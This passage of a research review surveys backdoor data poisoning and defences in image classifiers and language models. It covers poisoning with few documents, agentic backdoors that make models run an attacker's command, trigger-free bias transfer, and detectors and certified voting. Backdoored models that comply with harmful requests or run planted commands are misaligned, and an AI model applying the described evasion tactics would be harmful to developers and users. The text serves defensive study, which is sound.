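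| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning (modified) | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| Cognitive distillation | 50.5% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

A sixth standard defence, based on image frequencies, deleted so much of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data that clean accuracy fell to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing.

The averages hide some complete reversals. Spectral signatures reduced the dimple attack's success rate to 1.9% when it was the only attack, but the rate was 99.8% when the other six were present. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can trigger. Alex and colleagues point out that a small pattern is no longer unusual when seven of ten classes are under attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method's results were also identical to those with no defence on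 the traffic signs, where six attacks can target at most six of the 43 classes.

The row for Anti-Backdoor Learning is little evidence of how well the original method works. Alex and colleagues found its unlearning step unstable, so they instead deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. Deleting the images that the method isolates had already failed in the original paper's experiments.

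The detector of Khaddaj and colleagues was not part of the comparison, but it would probably have trouble with its usual settings. About 4,000 of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, and the detector deletes 5,000. It would remove all the poison only if it ranked at most 1,000 of the 46,000 clean images, or about 2%, above the lowest-ranked poisoned image. Its best AUROC in the eight experiments was 95.5%, which means a random clean image outranked a random poisoned one 4.5% of the time. At that rate, some poison would survive unless the defender deleted more data, and the defender would have to guess how much more.

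### BaDLoss and triggers that the network learns slowly

BaDLoss, the defence that Alex and colleagues propose, uses learning speed but does not assume that poisoned examples are the fast ones. It needs a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean, and works as follows:

1. Add 250 trusted images to the training set and train a network for 30 epochs.
2. Record the loss on every image after each epoch, skipping epochs in which the average loss suddenly jumps. Each image now has a list of losses, its loss curve.
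3. Measure the distance from each image's curve to the 50 most similar curves of trusted images, and average the 50 distances.
4. Delete the 40% of images with the largest average distance and train a new network on the rest.

If $s_i$ is the loss curve of image $i$ and $N_i$ is the set of the 50 nearest trusted curves, the score is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\in N_i}\|s_i-g\|_2.$$

In an invented example, the trusted loss curves are all close to (2.0, 1.2, 0.6) over three epochs. A clean image with the curve (1.8, 1.0, 0.5) is 0.3 away from them. A poisoned image that the network learns immediately, with the curve (0.3, 0.1, 0.0), is 2.1 away, and one that it learns slowly, with the curve (2.4, 2.3, 2.1), is 1.9 away. BaDLoss ranks both poisoned images far above the clean one, while a defence that looks only for low losses would miss the poisoned image that is learned slowly.

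This matters because both kinds of poison occur. On CIFAR-10, the loss curves of all seven attacks differed from those of clean images, but some fell faster and others more slowly. With the random-noise trigger, poisoned images were much harder to learn than clean ones at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high enough rate. In an expanded version of the study, published by Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues in 2025, the loss on Narcissus images was higher than on clean ones until epoch 10 and lower afterwards.

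Alex and colleagues argue that these results also count against the assumption of Khaddaj and colleagues, because the strongest feature should be the easiest to learn. But learning speed is how quickly the loss changes during one training run, while feature strength is how much the trained network changes when the dataset has one more example. The network learned the random-noise attack slowly at a low rate, yet the attack succeeded on nearly every triggered image, so its poisoned images must have raised the margin a lot by the end of training. Slow learning is therefore only weak evidence against the strongest-feature assumption, though it is strong evidence against defences that look for low losses.

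BaDLoss was by far the best defence in the comparison when all attacks were present. The amount of data it deletes does not explain this, since deleting 40% of the data at random would still leave about 300 of an attack's 500 poisoned images. In the expanded study, it also lowered the average attack success rate on ImageNet from 88.6% to 15.6%.

The method did not stop every attack, though. With all attacks present, the stripes still succeeded 33.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the high-frequency pattern succeeded 49.3% of the time on the traffic signs. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. Alex and colleagues warn that losses on small classes may be erratic, which would cause the method to delete too much of those classes. The strongest-feature detector may similarly delete rare groups.

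An informed attacker could also choose a trigger and a poisoning rate for which the poisoned curves match the clean ones. With the random-noise attack, for example, if poisoned images are slower than clean ones at a low rate and faster at a high rate, the two may look alike at some rate in between. The attacker would need similar training data to find that rate.

### A trigger that is weaker in training than at test time

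The argument that an effective attack needs a strong trigger depends on the attacker using the same trigger in training and at test time. Early work treated any difference between the two triggers as a weakness of the attack. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks with a fixed trigger are vulnerable if the trigger in test images doesn't match the one in training, and looked for ways to use this as a defence.

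In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the size, opacity or distortion of the trigger separately in training and test images, for seven kinds of attack. The attacks usually worked less well when the test trigger was weaker than the training trigger. When the test trigger was stronger, they often worked as well as attacks with matching triggers, or better.

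Some of their results on handwritten digits show that a backdoor trained with a weak trigger can be more effective when the trigger is stronger at test time. In one case, the trigger in the training images was a very faint white square, and the attack did hardly better than chance on test images with the same faint square. When the test images had the square at full opacity, the network assigned 35.5% of them to the target class, compared with 9.8% for a network without a backdoor.

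Neither Khaddaj and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested the strongest-feature detector on attacks with a deliberately faint training trigger, so what follows is an inference. The output function $g$ averages the margin over poisoned training images, so it measures the response to the trigger at its training strength. Suppose that without the trigger, "airplane" scores 8 below the top class on a typical poisoned image. After training on 100 poisoned images, the faint trigger raises the margin by 2, to −6, and the full trigger raises it by 10, to 2, so the attack works at test time. But $g$ has risen by only 2 over 99 steps, or about 0.02 per image, a tenth of the strength of the invented red square at 50 images. Many natural features could be stronger.

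The experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues include a milder mismatch, a three-part trigger that appears in full only at test time. The detector worked in all eight experiments, so it can apparently handle this mismatch. However, each part is a distinct pattern that a network can learn without the others. The adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues, which also weaken the trigger in training, would be a harder test.

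The attacker can't make the training trigger arbitrarily faint. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* derives the best training strength $\alpha$ for a fixed test trigger in a linear model trained with squared loss. The sensitivity to the trigger that the model learns is approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ do not depend on $\alpha$. It rises from zero, peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. The number $C$ is roughly proportional to the poisoning rate, so an attacker who uses a quarter as many poisoned examples should make the training trigger about twice as strong. A faint trigger and a small number of poisoned images are therefore hard to combine, at least in this model. The paper found the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison, but it did not test there how the peak moves with the rate.

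The training data may not even contain the trigger that the attacker later uses. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Lilith* that triggers absent from training can activate a backdoor that the network learned from a different trigger.

### Triggers that hardly show inside the trained network

A trigger can also be strong by one measure and weak by another. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors that examine a trained network without access to its training data. Several assume that the backdoor uses a distinctive part of the latent representation. To find this part, a detector such as BTI-DBF divides the representation into one part that should be enough to classify clean images correctly and another that should give wrong answers when used alone. If there is a backdoor, the second part should contain it.

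Xu and colleagues measured how wrong these answers are for five attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the loss on clean images when the final layer receives only the second part, and how many of the 20 backdoored networks each detector identified.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Loss from the second part | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF, repaired | Neural Cleanse | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 99.7% | 0.26 | 5 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
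| Blend (pattern over the whole image) | 100.0% | 0.20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.6% | 2.34 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 20 |
| IAD (trigger differs for each image) | 99.6% | 2.25 | 19 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Bpp (fewer colours) | 100.0% | 2.80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

All five attacks succeed almost every time, but the loss is about ten times as high for the three newer attacks as for the two older ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the older triggers are less prominent in the representation, and that newer detectors miss them because they look for prominent triggers. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that searches for small patterns in the image, detects the older triggers but misses the newer ones.

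The evidence for this explanation is uneven. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, and a network whose final layer receives almost no input has roughly the same loss. For IAD, the division left only 4% of the representation in the second part, so the loss of 2.25 may reflect missing information rather than a prominent backdoor. The same could be true of WaNet, for which the division left 10%. Only Bpp has a loss clearly above 2.3. BTI-DBF also missed 13 of the 20 WaNet networks, although WaNet is supposed to be one of the prominent attacks.

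Part of the problem was a flaw in BTI-DBF itself, which could put the whole representation into the first part and leave the second part empty. Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the first part, and the repaired version found most of the backdoors.

Their own detector, BAN, also makes the small change to the network's weights that most increases the loss on a few clean images. The resulting errors are spread over all classes in a normal network but concentrated in the target class in a backdoored one. Across three network designs, BAN classified 97.2% of networks correctly, compared with 86.4% for the repaired BTI-DBF. BAN raised no false alarms on 60 clean networks, while the repaired BTI-DBF raised nine.

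Prominence in this sense differs from feature strength as Khaddaj and colleagues define it. Their dirty-label experiments used small patterns much like the BadNets patch, and the poisoned images had a very strong effect on one another. So the same kind of trigger can be strong in the training data but hard to find in the representation. The attacks being compared also differ in more than their triggers. In Xu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker supplies the trained network. An attack such as IAD trains the network and the trigger together, which someone who can only poison data cannot do.

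### What the attacker has to pay

A backdoor with low prominence takes no extra effort and doesn't make the attack less reliable, since the patch and the blended pattern are among the simplest triggers and succeed almost every time. Strong natural features also take no effort, though the attacker has little control over them. The attacker could in principle plant harmless decoys to fill the 10% of images that the defense deletes, but on CIFAR-10 this could take thousands of images.

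Saturation requires extra poisoned images. Where an attacker can add images automatically, going from 75 to 250 may take little effort, but larger attacks are easier to find in the latent representations. Using both kinds of detector therefore restricts the attacker more than using either alone. Planting several backdoors also requires more images if one person plants them all. Independent attackers each supply only their own, and the traffic-sign results show that they can even help one another by accident.

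An attacker who poisons the training data with a faint trigger has to use a more conspicuous one at test time, which is easier for a defender monitoring the inputs to notice. Lin and colleagues measured how the strength of the test trigger affects detection by Scale-Up, a detector for triggered inputs, on a network trained with a full-strength trigger. Using the trigger at 70% strength at test time lowered the detector's AUROC from 96% to 62%, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 91.6%. An attacker who makes the training trigger faint gives up this way of hiding the test trigger. On a physical object such as a stop sign, the size of the sticker also limits how strong the test trigger can be.

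## Does the assumption hold in language models?

Khaddaj and colleagues ran their detector on CIFAR-10, and repeating the procedure with 100,000 large language models would be too expensive for anyone. The evidence about language models therefore comes from other kinds of experiment. This evidence suggests that an attack with a rare trigger phrase fits the assumption fairly well, while an attack that spreads a slight bias over thousands of ordinary answers hardly fits the definitions behind the assumption.

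A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers first pretrain it on huge amounts of web text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of instructions and answers. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage.

### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

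The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is unpredictable, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

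A second experiment continued the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The poisoning rate varied between 0.1% and 5%, but the attack had similar success rates in runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. It needed more examples only when many of them were in the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

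Fine-tuning gave the same result. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

A likely reason is that clean text never contains a rare trigger. A document about gardening doesn't teach the model how to continue after the trigger, so it doesn't counteract the poison. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the size of the clean set. Clean text does have some effect, though. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone, the language switch slowly became less reliable. Larger models may also learn more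 from each example, which would help offset the additional clean text.

### Is the rare trigger the strongest feature?

Such a trigger probably has a large effect for its small support. As the number of poisoned documents rises from 100 to 250, the increase in perplexity grows from below 50 to above 200, so each additional document adds about one point or more on average. Perplexity is not the margin that Khaddaj and colleagues use, but it shows a similar rise. It is less certain that their procedure would detect this rise, because a random half of the data would contain only about 125 of the 250 documents, which may be too few to teach the model the trigger.

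The assumption also requires that no other feature found in 250 documents is as strong, and web text contains many that might be. For example, if 250 websites have copied a licence text or a prayer, the model also learns to continue its opening in one particular way. Souly and colleagues did not compare their trigger with such passages. The detector's usual step of deleting the top 10% would also remove 26 billion tokens from the largest model's training text to get rid of 420,000 poisoned tokens.

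Learning speed would be a poor way to detect this attack. The gibberish consists of random draws from about 200,000 tokens, so even the best possible prediction has a loss of about $\ln 200{,}000 \approx 12$ per token, far above the loss on ordinary text. A defence that looks for unusually low losses would miss these documents, although a filter for unreadable text might catch them.

### When the trigger is an ordinary string

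Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model further on clean data. They designed the poisoned data to make the finished model run a command of the attacker's choice.

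One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any ordinary file path that contained a certain company's name. A prompt counted as a success if the model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the path trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare string. With the path trigger, the rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

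Part of the difference between the triggers may come from the test prompts. The path was a natural part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. But moving the string to a random place in the task made little difference (12.5%). A trigger therefore doesn't have to be rare to be effective. The models also responded to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so they had learned a whole family of strings as the trigger.

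At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack of Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as the attack with 250 documents. They also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of the smaller attack, and the largest model still sometimes ran the command.

### A bias spread over ordinary answers

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that needs no trigger. They fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday instructions from a standard set of 52,000. One answer is "59°", in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Together, the answers carry a bias in favour of Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, even though filters had removed any with a detectable reference to the target.

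Draganov and colleagues measured the effect by asking each model 50 variants of a question about its favourite thing in a category and counting how often the model named the target. Models trained on comparable clean answers almost never named it. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini after several defences had filtered or rewritten the biased data.

| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | United Kingdom |
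|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 57% | 36% |
| Language model that knows the attack and the target | 68% | 46% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting of every answer by another model | 24% | 32% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 56% | 34% | 0% | 36% |

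None of the 11 defences tested, a count that seems to include random deletion, stopped the attack for all four targets. Rewriting the answers often weakened the bias, and the classifier removed the bias in favour of Stalin. The word-frequency check and the language model used to judge each example flagged at most 5.8% of the biased answers, about the same share as they flag in clean data. Both caught every poisoned example in an ordinary backdoor dataset with the trigger word "BadMagick".

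The failure of activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE is weaker evidence than it looks. Draganov and colleagues applied these methods to vectors from a separate model that summarises sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the poison would stand out in the activations of the trained model. Every example in these datasets was also poisoned, so there was no clean group for the poison to separate from, and the data left after any filtering were still 100% poisoned.

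### Why the share matters here

In this attack, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found instead that success depended on the number.

A small model of training explains how both results can be right. Let $b$ be the strength of a preference that the model expresses in all its answers. Biased answers pull $b$ towards 1 and neutral ones pull it towards 0. If a share $p$ of the examples is biased, training minimises

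$$p(b-1)^2+(1-p)\,b^2,$$

and the minimum is at $b=p$. Only the share matters, because every neutral answer works against the bias.

Now suppose the behaviour should appear only after a rare trigger, and let $c$ be the behaviour's strength when the trigger is present. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so $c$ appears only in the term $p(c-1)^2$, which is smallest at $c=1$ for any positive $p$. The number of poisoned examples still matters, because each update moves $c$ only part of the way towards 1.

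A result from Draganov and colleagues also fits this account. They started with biased answers to open-ended questions and filled the rest of the dataset with either clean answers or biased answers to narrow questions, such as sums. The bias was much stronger with the narrow answers. These may carry some bias of their own, or they may not counteract the bias from the open-ended answers as the clean ones do.

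### Which examples have the trigger?

Measuring a feature's strength starts with the set of training examples that have the feature. If the whole dataset is biased, every example has it. The estimate of Khaddaj and colleagues then cannot be computed, because it subtracts the average weight of the examples without the feature, and there are none.

If only part of the data is biased, the biased answers form a set that the attacker can identify. But the set's strength would measure how well the model predicts further answers like "59°", while the attacker cares about how the model answers questions about its favourite religion. Each example also contributes little. If roughly 50,000 answers raise the rate at which a model names Catholicism from near zero to 66%, one answer adds about a thousandth of a percentage point on average.

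Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, with a faint association with Reagan in the questions and a bias towards Catholicism in the answers. The trained models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and to a lesser degree when it mentioned the United States. Filters had removed detectable references to both Reagan and Catholicism from the poisoned examples. If they worked, the trigger that the attacker uses at test time has no support at all in the poison. Something in the examples must be related to it, but Draganov and colleagues could not say what, so a detector has no property to count. (The attack was also unreliable. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger for praise of Reagan, worked much worse.)

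A more conventional backdoor can also respond to triggers outside the set the attacker poisoned. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models with phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", as triggers, and held out the name "Joe Biden" for testing. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, up to 97% of the time, so the model had learned something closer to "prominent American politician" as the trigger.

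### Searching a finished model for its trigger

The Biden experiment is part of a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most were fine-tuned on at most a few thousand examples, 10% of which were poisoned. The backdoor behaviours include complying with harmful requests and labelling harmful messages as safe. The defender knows which behaviour to look for and can inspect the model's parameters, but has no training data.

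The simplest search attaches each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In the other 11 it ranked much lower, such as 23rd in one model and 345th in another.

The trigger can rank low because many other strings work as well. Hughes and colleagues found that the poisoned models often became easy to jailbreak, so many different additions to a prompt could make them drop their safeguards. In one Llama model, the median non-trigger token worked 53% of the time. In a model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the attacker's label, so the trigger's rank would be meaningless even if it came first. A defender would at least notice that something is wrong with such a model.

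The look-up also had an advantage that a real defender lacks, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. A defender could test every token in the vocabulary but not every phrase, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million possible pairs.

Searches that follow the model's gradients can build longer strings. In the benchmark they found jailbreaks and never the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues therefore tried to tell the two apart by the curvature of the model. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly the model with parameters $\theta$ is inclined to refuse the input $x$. The matrix

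$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of the parameters on refusal, and $\sigma_1$ is its largest singular value. For a candidate string $c$, the search computes

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

A planted trigger makes the model bypass the parameters that normally produce a refusal, so $\rho$ should be low. With an ordinary jailbreak, $\rho$ tends to be higher. For the politicians' names, $\rho$ was between 0.14 and 0.22.

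In a blog post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this curvature score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches. The comparison favours the curvature search, which seems to have picked from a list that included the trigger, while the gradient searches had to construct it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract on the same work, also concludes that no technique reliably finds the backdoors, although some can detect that a model has been poisoned.

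### Harmless behaviours that look like backdoors

Hughes and colleagues argue in the same post that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim cannot succeed. A normal model given "Respond Spanish:" before a text will answer in Spanish. This works like a backdoor, in that a short phrase reliably changes the model's behaviour, and countless other phrases do the same. A search for phrases with large effects will therefore find mostly harmless ones. Natural triggers in image classifiers cause the same difficulty, but those are accidents of the data, while language models are meant to follow instructions.

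The argument is strong against a search that ranks phrases by effect alone. It is weaker against the assumption of Khaddaj and colleagues, who compare the trigger only with features that appear in equally many training examples. Instructions to answer in a certain language are presumably common in training data, so the assumption doesn't require a trigger with 250 examples to have a stronger effect than they do. But a defender who has only the finished model can't limit the comparison in this way, because they can't tell from the model how many examples taught it each behaviour.

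There is also evidence that planted and harmless behaviours use the same parts of a model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined the Gaperon models, in which certain triggers cause a switch to French or German. It compared the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that matter most for the trigger with those that matter most for the output language in normal use. Three to six heads out of ten were shared (an overlap score of 0.18 to 0.43). The paper concludes that the triggers take over existing language components rather than forming new ones. The study covers only one family of models and one kind of behaviour, and such overlap is especially likely when the trigger switches the language.

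Some searches avoid ranking phrases by their effect on behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) presents a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce some of this text, then looks for phrases that cause unusual attention patterns. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but Hughes and colleagues object that it relies on one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a score for every token from the early layers of the suspect model. In its worked example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranks first among 49,152 tokens. The example illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

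Training a model more intensely on poisoned data doesn't necessarily make the backdoor easier to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that reconstruct the trigger or that learn from examples of backdoored models. Both kinds did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more aggressively or more cautiously than in the standard benchmarks.

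### A backdoor that hides behind the clean classes

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) gives a clear example of a backdoor that becomes harder to detect as it gets stronger. The models reason in a series of internal vectors instead of writing out their steps. The attacker controls the whole training process and directly adjusts the internal vector for the trigger word, which makes the attack more powerful than data poisoning.

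Parekh applied a spectral method, which finds the direction of greatest variation, to the internal vectors of a small model that answers true-or-false questions. The method separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUROC of 99.2% when the model had only partly learned the backdoor, but only 58.7% once the model had fully learned it. By then the vectors for triggered inputs had gathered tightly around the position of the wrong answer, and the direction of greatest variation separated the two clean classes, "true" and "false".

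The trigger's signal was still there. A simple classifier, given labels for which inputs had the trigger, separated them perfectly from the rest. The poison was visible along some direction, but not the one with the most variation, as with the weak trigger that spectral signatures miss in image data.

Triggered inputs are usually expected to be outliers, but a result from a model with 3 billion parameters suggests that the reverse can even be true. Ranking inputs by their distance from the centre gave an AUROC of 0.1%, far below chance, because triggered inputs were almost always closer to the centre than clean ones. A defender could have found nearly all of them by looking for unusually typical inputs instead of outliers, but would have had no reason to do so in advance. Parekh's experiments show that this is possible, but they used small models that no company deploys and do not establish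 how common it is.

### Internal structure that backdoors share

Other studies find more regularity. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied three backdoors in Qwen3-8B using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many internal features, only a few of which are active at once. For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

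These five internal features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one of them stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. Suppressing another reduced the success of a backdoor in a sentiment classifier by 96%. But suppressing any single feature was not effective against every backdoor, and the success of one that the attacker had written directly into the parameters fell by at most 42%.

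Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to detect one jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. Its average AUROC was between 60.1% and 80.7%, depending on the model. This is better than chance and usually better than the simpler methods they compared it with, but it would cause many false alarms. Blocking the shared internal features during fine-tuning worked better. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3% and that of the sentiment backdoor from 100% to 8.6%, without knowledge of the trigger.

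The method still relies on a kind of strongest-feature assumption, because it selects whatever changes most between the clean and the backdoored model. The difference is that the defender measures these changes on known backdoors and hopes that new ones will resemble them. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test attackers who try to avoid the shared features.

Whether a backdoor has its own internal features seems to depend on how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared a clean and a poisoned text classifier, each with and without the trigger, and measured how far the target class's score exceeded the true class's. For one dirty-label attack with a phrase as the trigger, the trigger alone raised this difference by 0.5 in the clean model, and the poisoned parameters alone did not change it. Together they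 raised it by 18.7, so 18.2 of the increase appeared only when both were present.

Zeng and colleagues then looked at the 60 internal features that contributed most in each attack. In dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of these were active almost exclusively when a poisoned model saw the trigger. In clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 were, and the largest group, 23 to 26 features, also took part in normal processing. This is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' definitions, since learning a separate rule does less to help the network fit a clean-label example.

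It also helps explain why defences often work on only one kind of attack. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two defences that look for a separate backdoor signal lowered the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded around 90% of the time. Against a third defence, designed to disentangle internal features, dirty-label attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average and clean-label attacks 31%. Clean-label backdoors are still detectable despite the mixture. When Zeng and colleagues reset the internal features that deviated most from their values on a small clean set, average success fell below 10% for both kinds of attack.

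The evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor occupies a small part of the model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* reports that disabling about 3% of the attention heads reduced attack success by more than 90%. In Parekh's small model, disabling the ten most important heads, or 7% of the total, reduced attack success by only 37% and normal accuracy by almost as much. Hughes and colleagues removed increasing shares of the parameters from their benchmark models. Backdoors that suppress refusals weakened faster than general knowledge, but those that change the tone of the answers did not. With 90% of the parameters removed, the models did no better than chance on a knowledge test, while the tone backdoors worked between 61% and 81% of the time, up from 46% in the intact models.

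## Which defences do without the assumption, and what do they assume instead?

A defender doesn't always need to find the poisoned examples. If no small group of training examples can change the network's answer, it doesn't matter which examples the attacker controls or how strong the trigger is. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns this idea into a defence with a guarantee. Other defences still look for the poison or the trigger, but rely on different assumptions about poisoned data, triggers or attackers.

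### Voting with a guarantee

The method has three steps:

1. Divide the training set into $k$ parts. A fixed rule, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, decides which part an example goes into, whatever the other examples are.
2. Train one network on each part.
3. Show a test image to all $k$ networks and output the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

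An attacker who inserts or deletes one training example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. If class $c$ wins and $n_j$ is the number of votes for class $j$, the result stays the same for any number of insertions and deletions up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{j\neq c}\left(n_j+\mathbb{1}[j<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[j<c]$ is 1 if class $j$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by two because one changed vote can shrink the lead by two.

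Suppose 50 networks classify a photograph of a frog with a trigger on it. "Frog" gets 34 votes, "airplane" 14 and other classes 2. "Airplane" wins ties because it has the lower class number, so the formula gives $(34-15)/2=9.5$, rounded down to 9. If nine votes change from "frog" to "airplane", "frog" still leads by 25 to 23, but a tenth makes it 24 to 24 and "airplane" wins.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes because the altered copy can be assigned to a different part, in which case one network loses an example and another gains one. The guarantee in this example therefore covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

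The defender can compute all this from the suspect data. If the clean dataset is at most nine changes away, training on it would have given the same answer, "frog". *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protects against backdoors only if the trigger doesn't work without poisoning. For example, if fifty networks have each learned from genuine photographs that a yellow circle means "tennis ball", they will agree on the wrong answer by a large margin.

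Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that the guarantee covers for a given number of changes. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
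| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of parts, so a defender wants many parts, but each network then trains on fewer images. With 50 parts, a CIFAR-10 network trains on about 1,000 images, and the vote is right 70% of the time, compared with about 87% for the single networks of Khaddaj and colleagues. Half of the test images are safe against four altered training images. The checkerboard attack needs about 20, but it might still fail against the vote, since the guarantee is only a lower limit and most parts would contain at most one poisoned image.

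Voting assumes that common features are enough for good accuracy, but Khaddaj and colleagues object that rare ones matter too. If a rare dog breed appears in 20 photographs, about 33 of 50 networks will have none of them in their training data. The vote then can't learn the breed from those photographs, for the same reason that it can't learn a trigger from 20 images.

This limit may apply to every defence, not just voting. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if even the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if each network uses its data as efficiently as possible. If the conjecture is true, better guarantees require networks that can learn from fewer examples.

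### Getting more out of the votes

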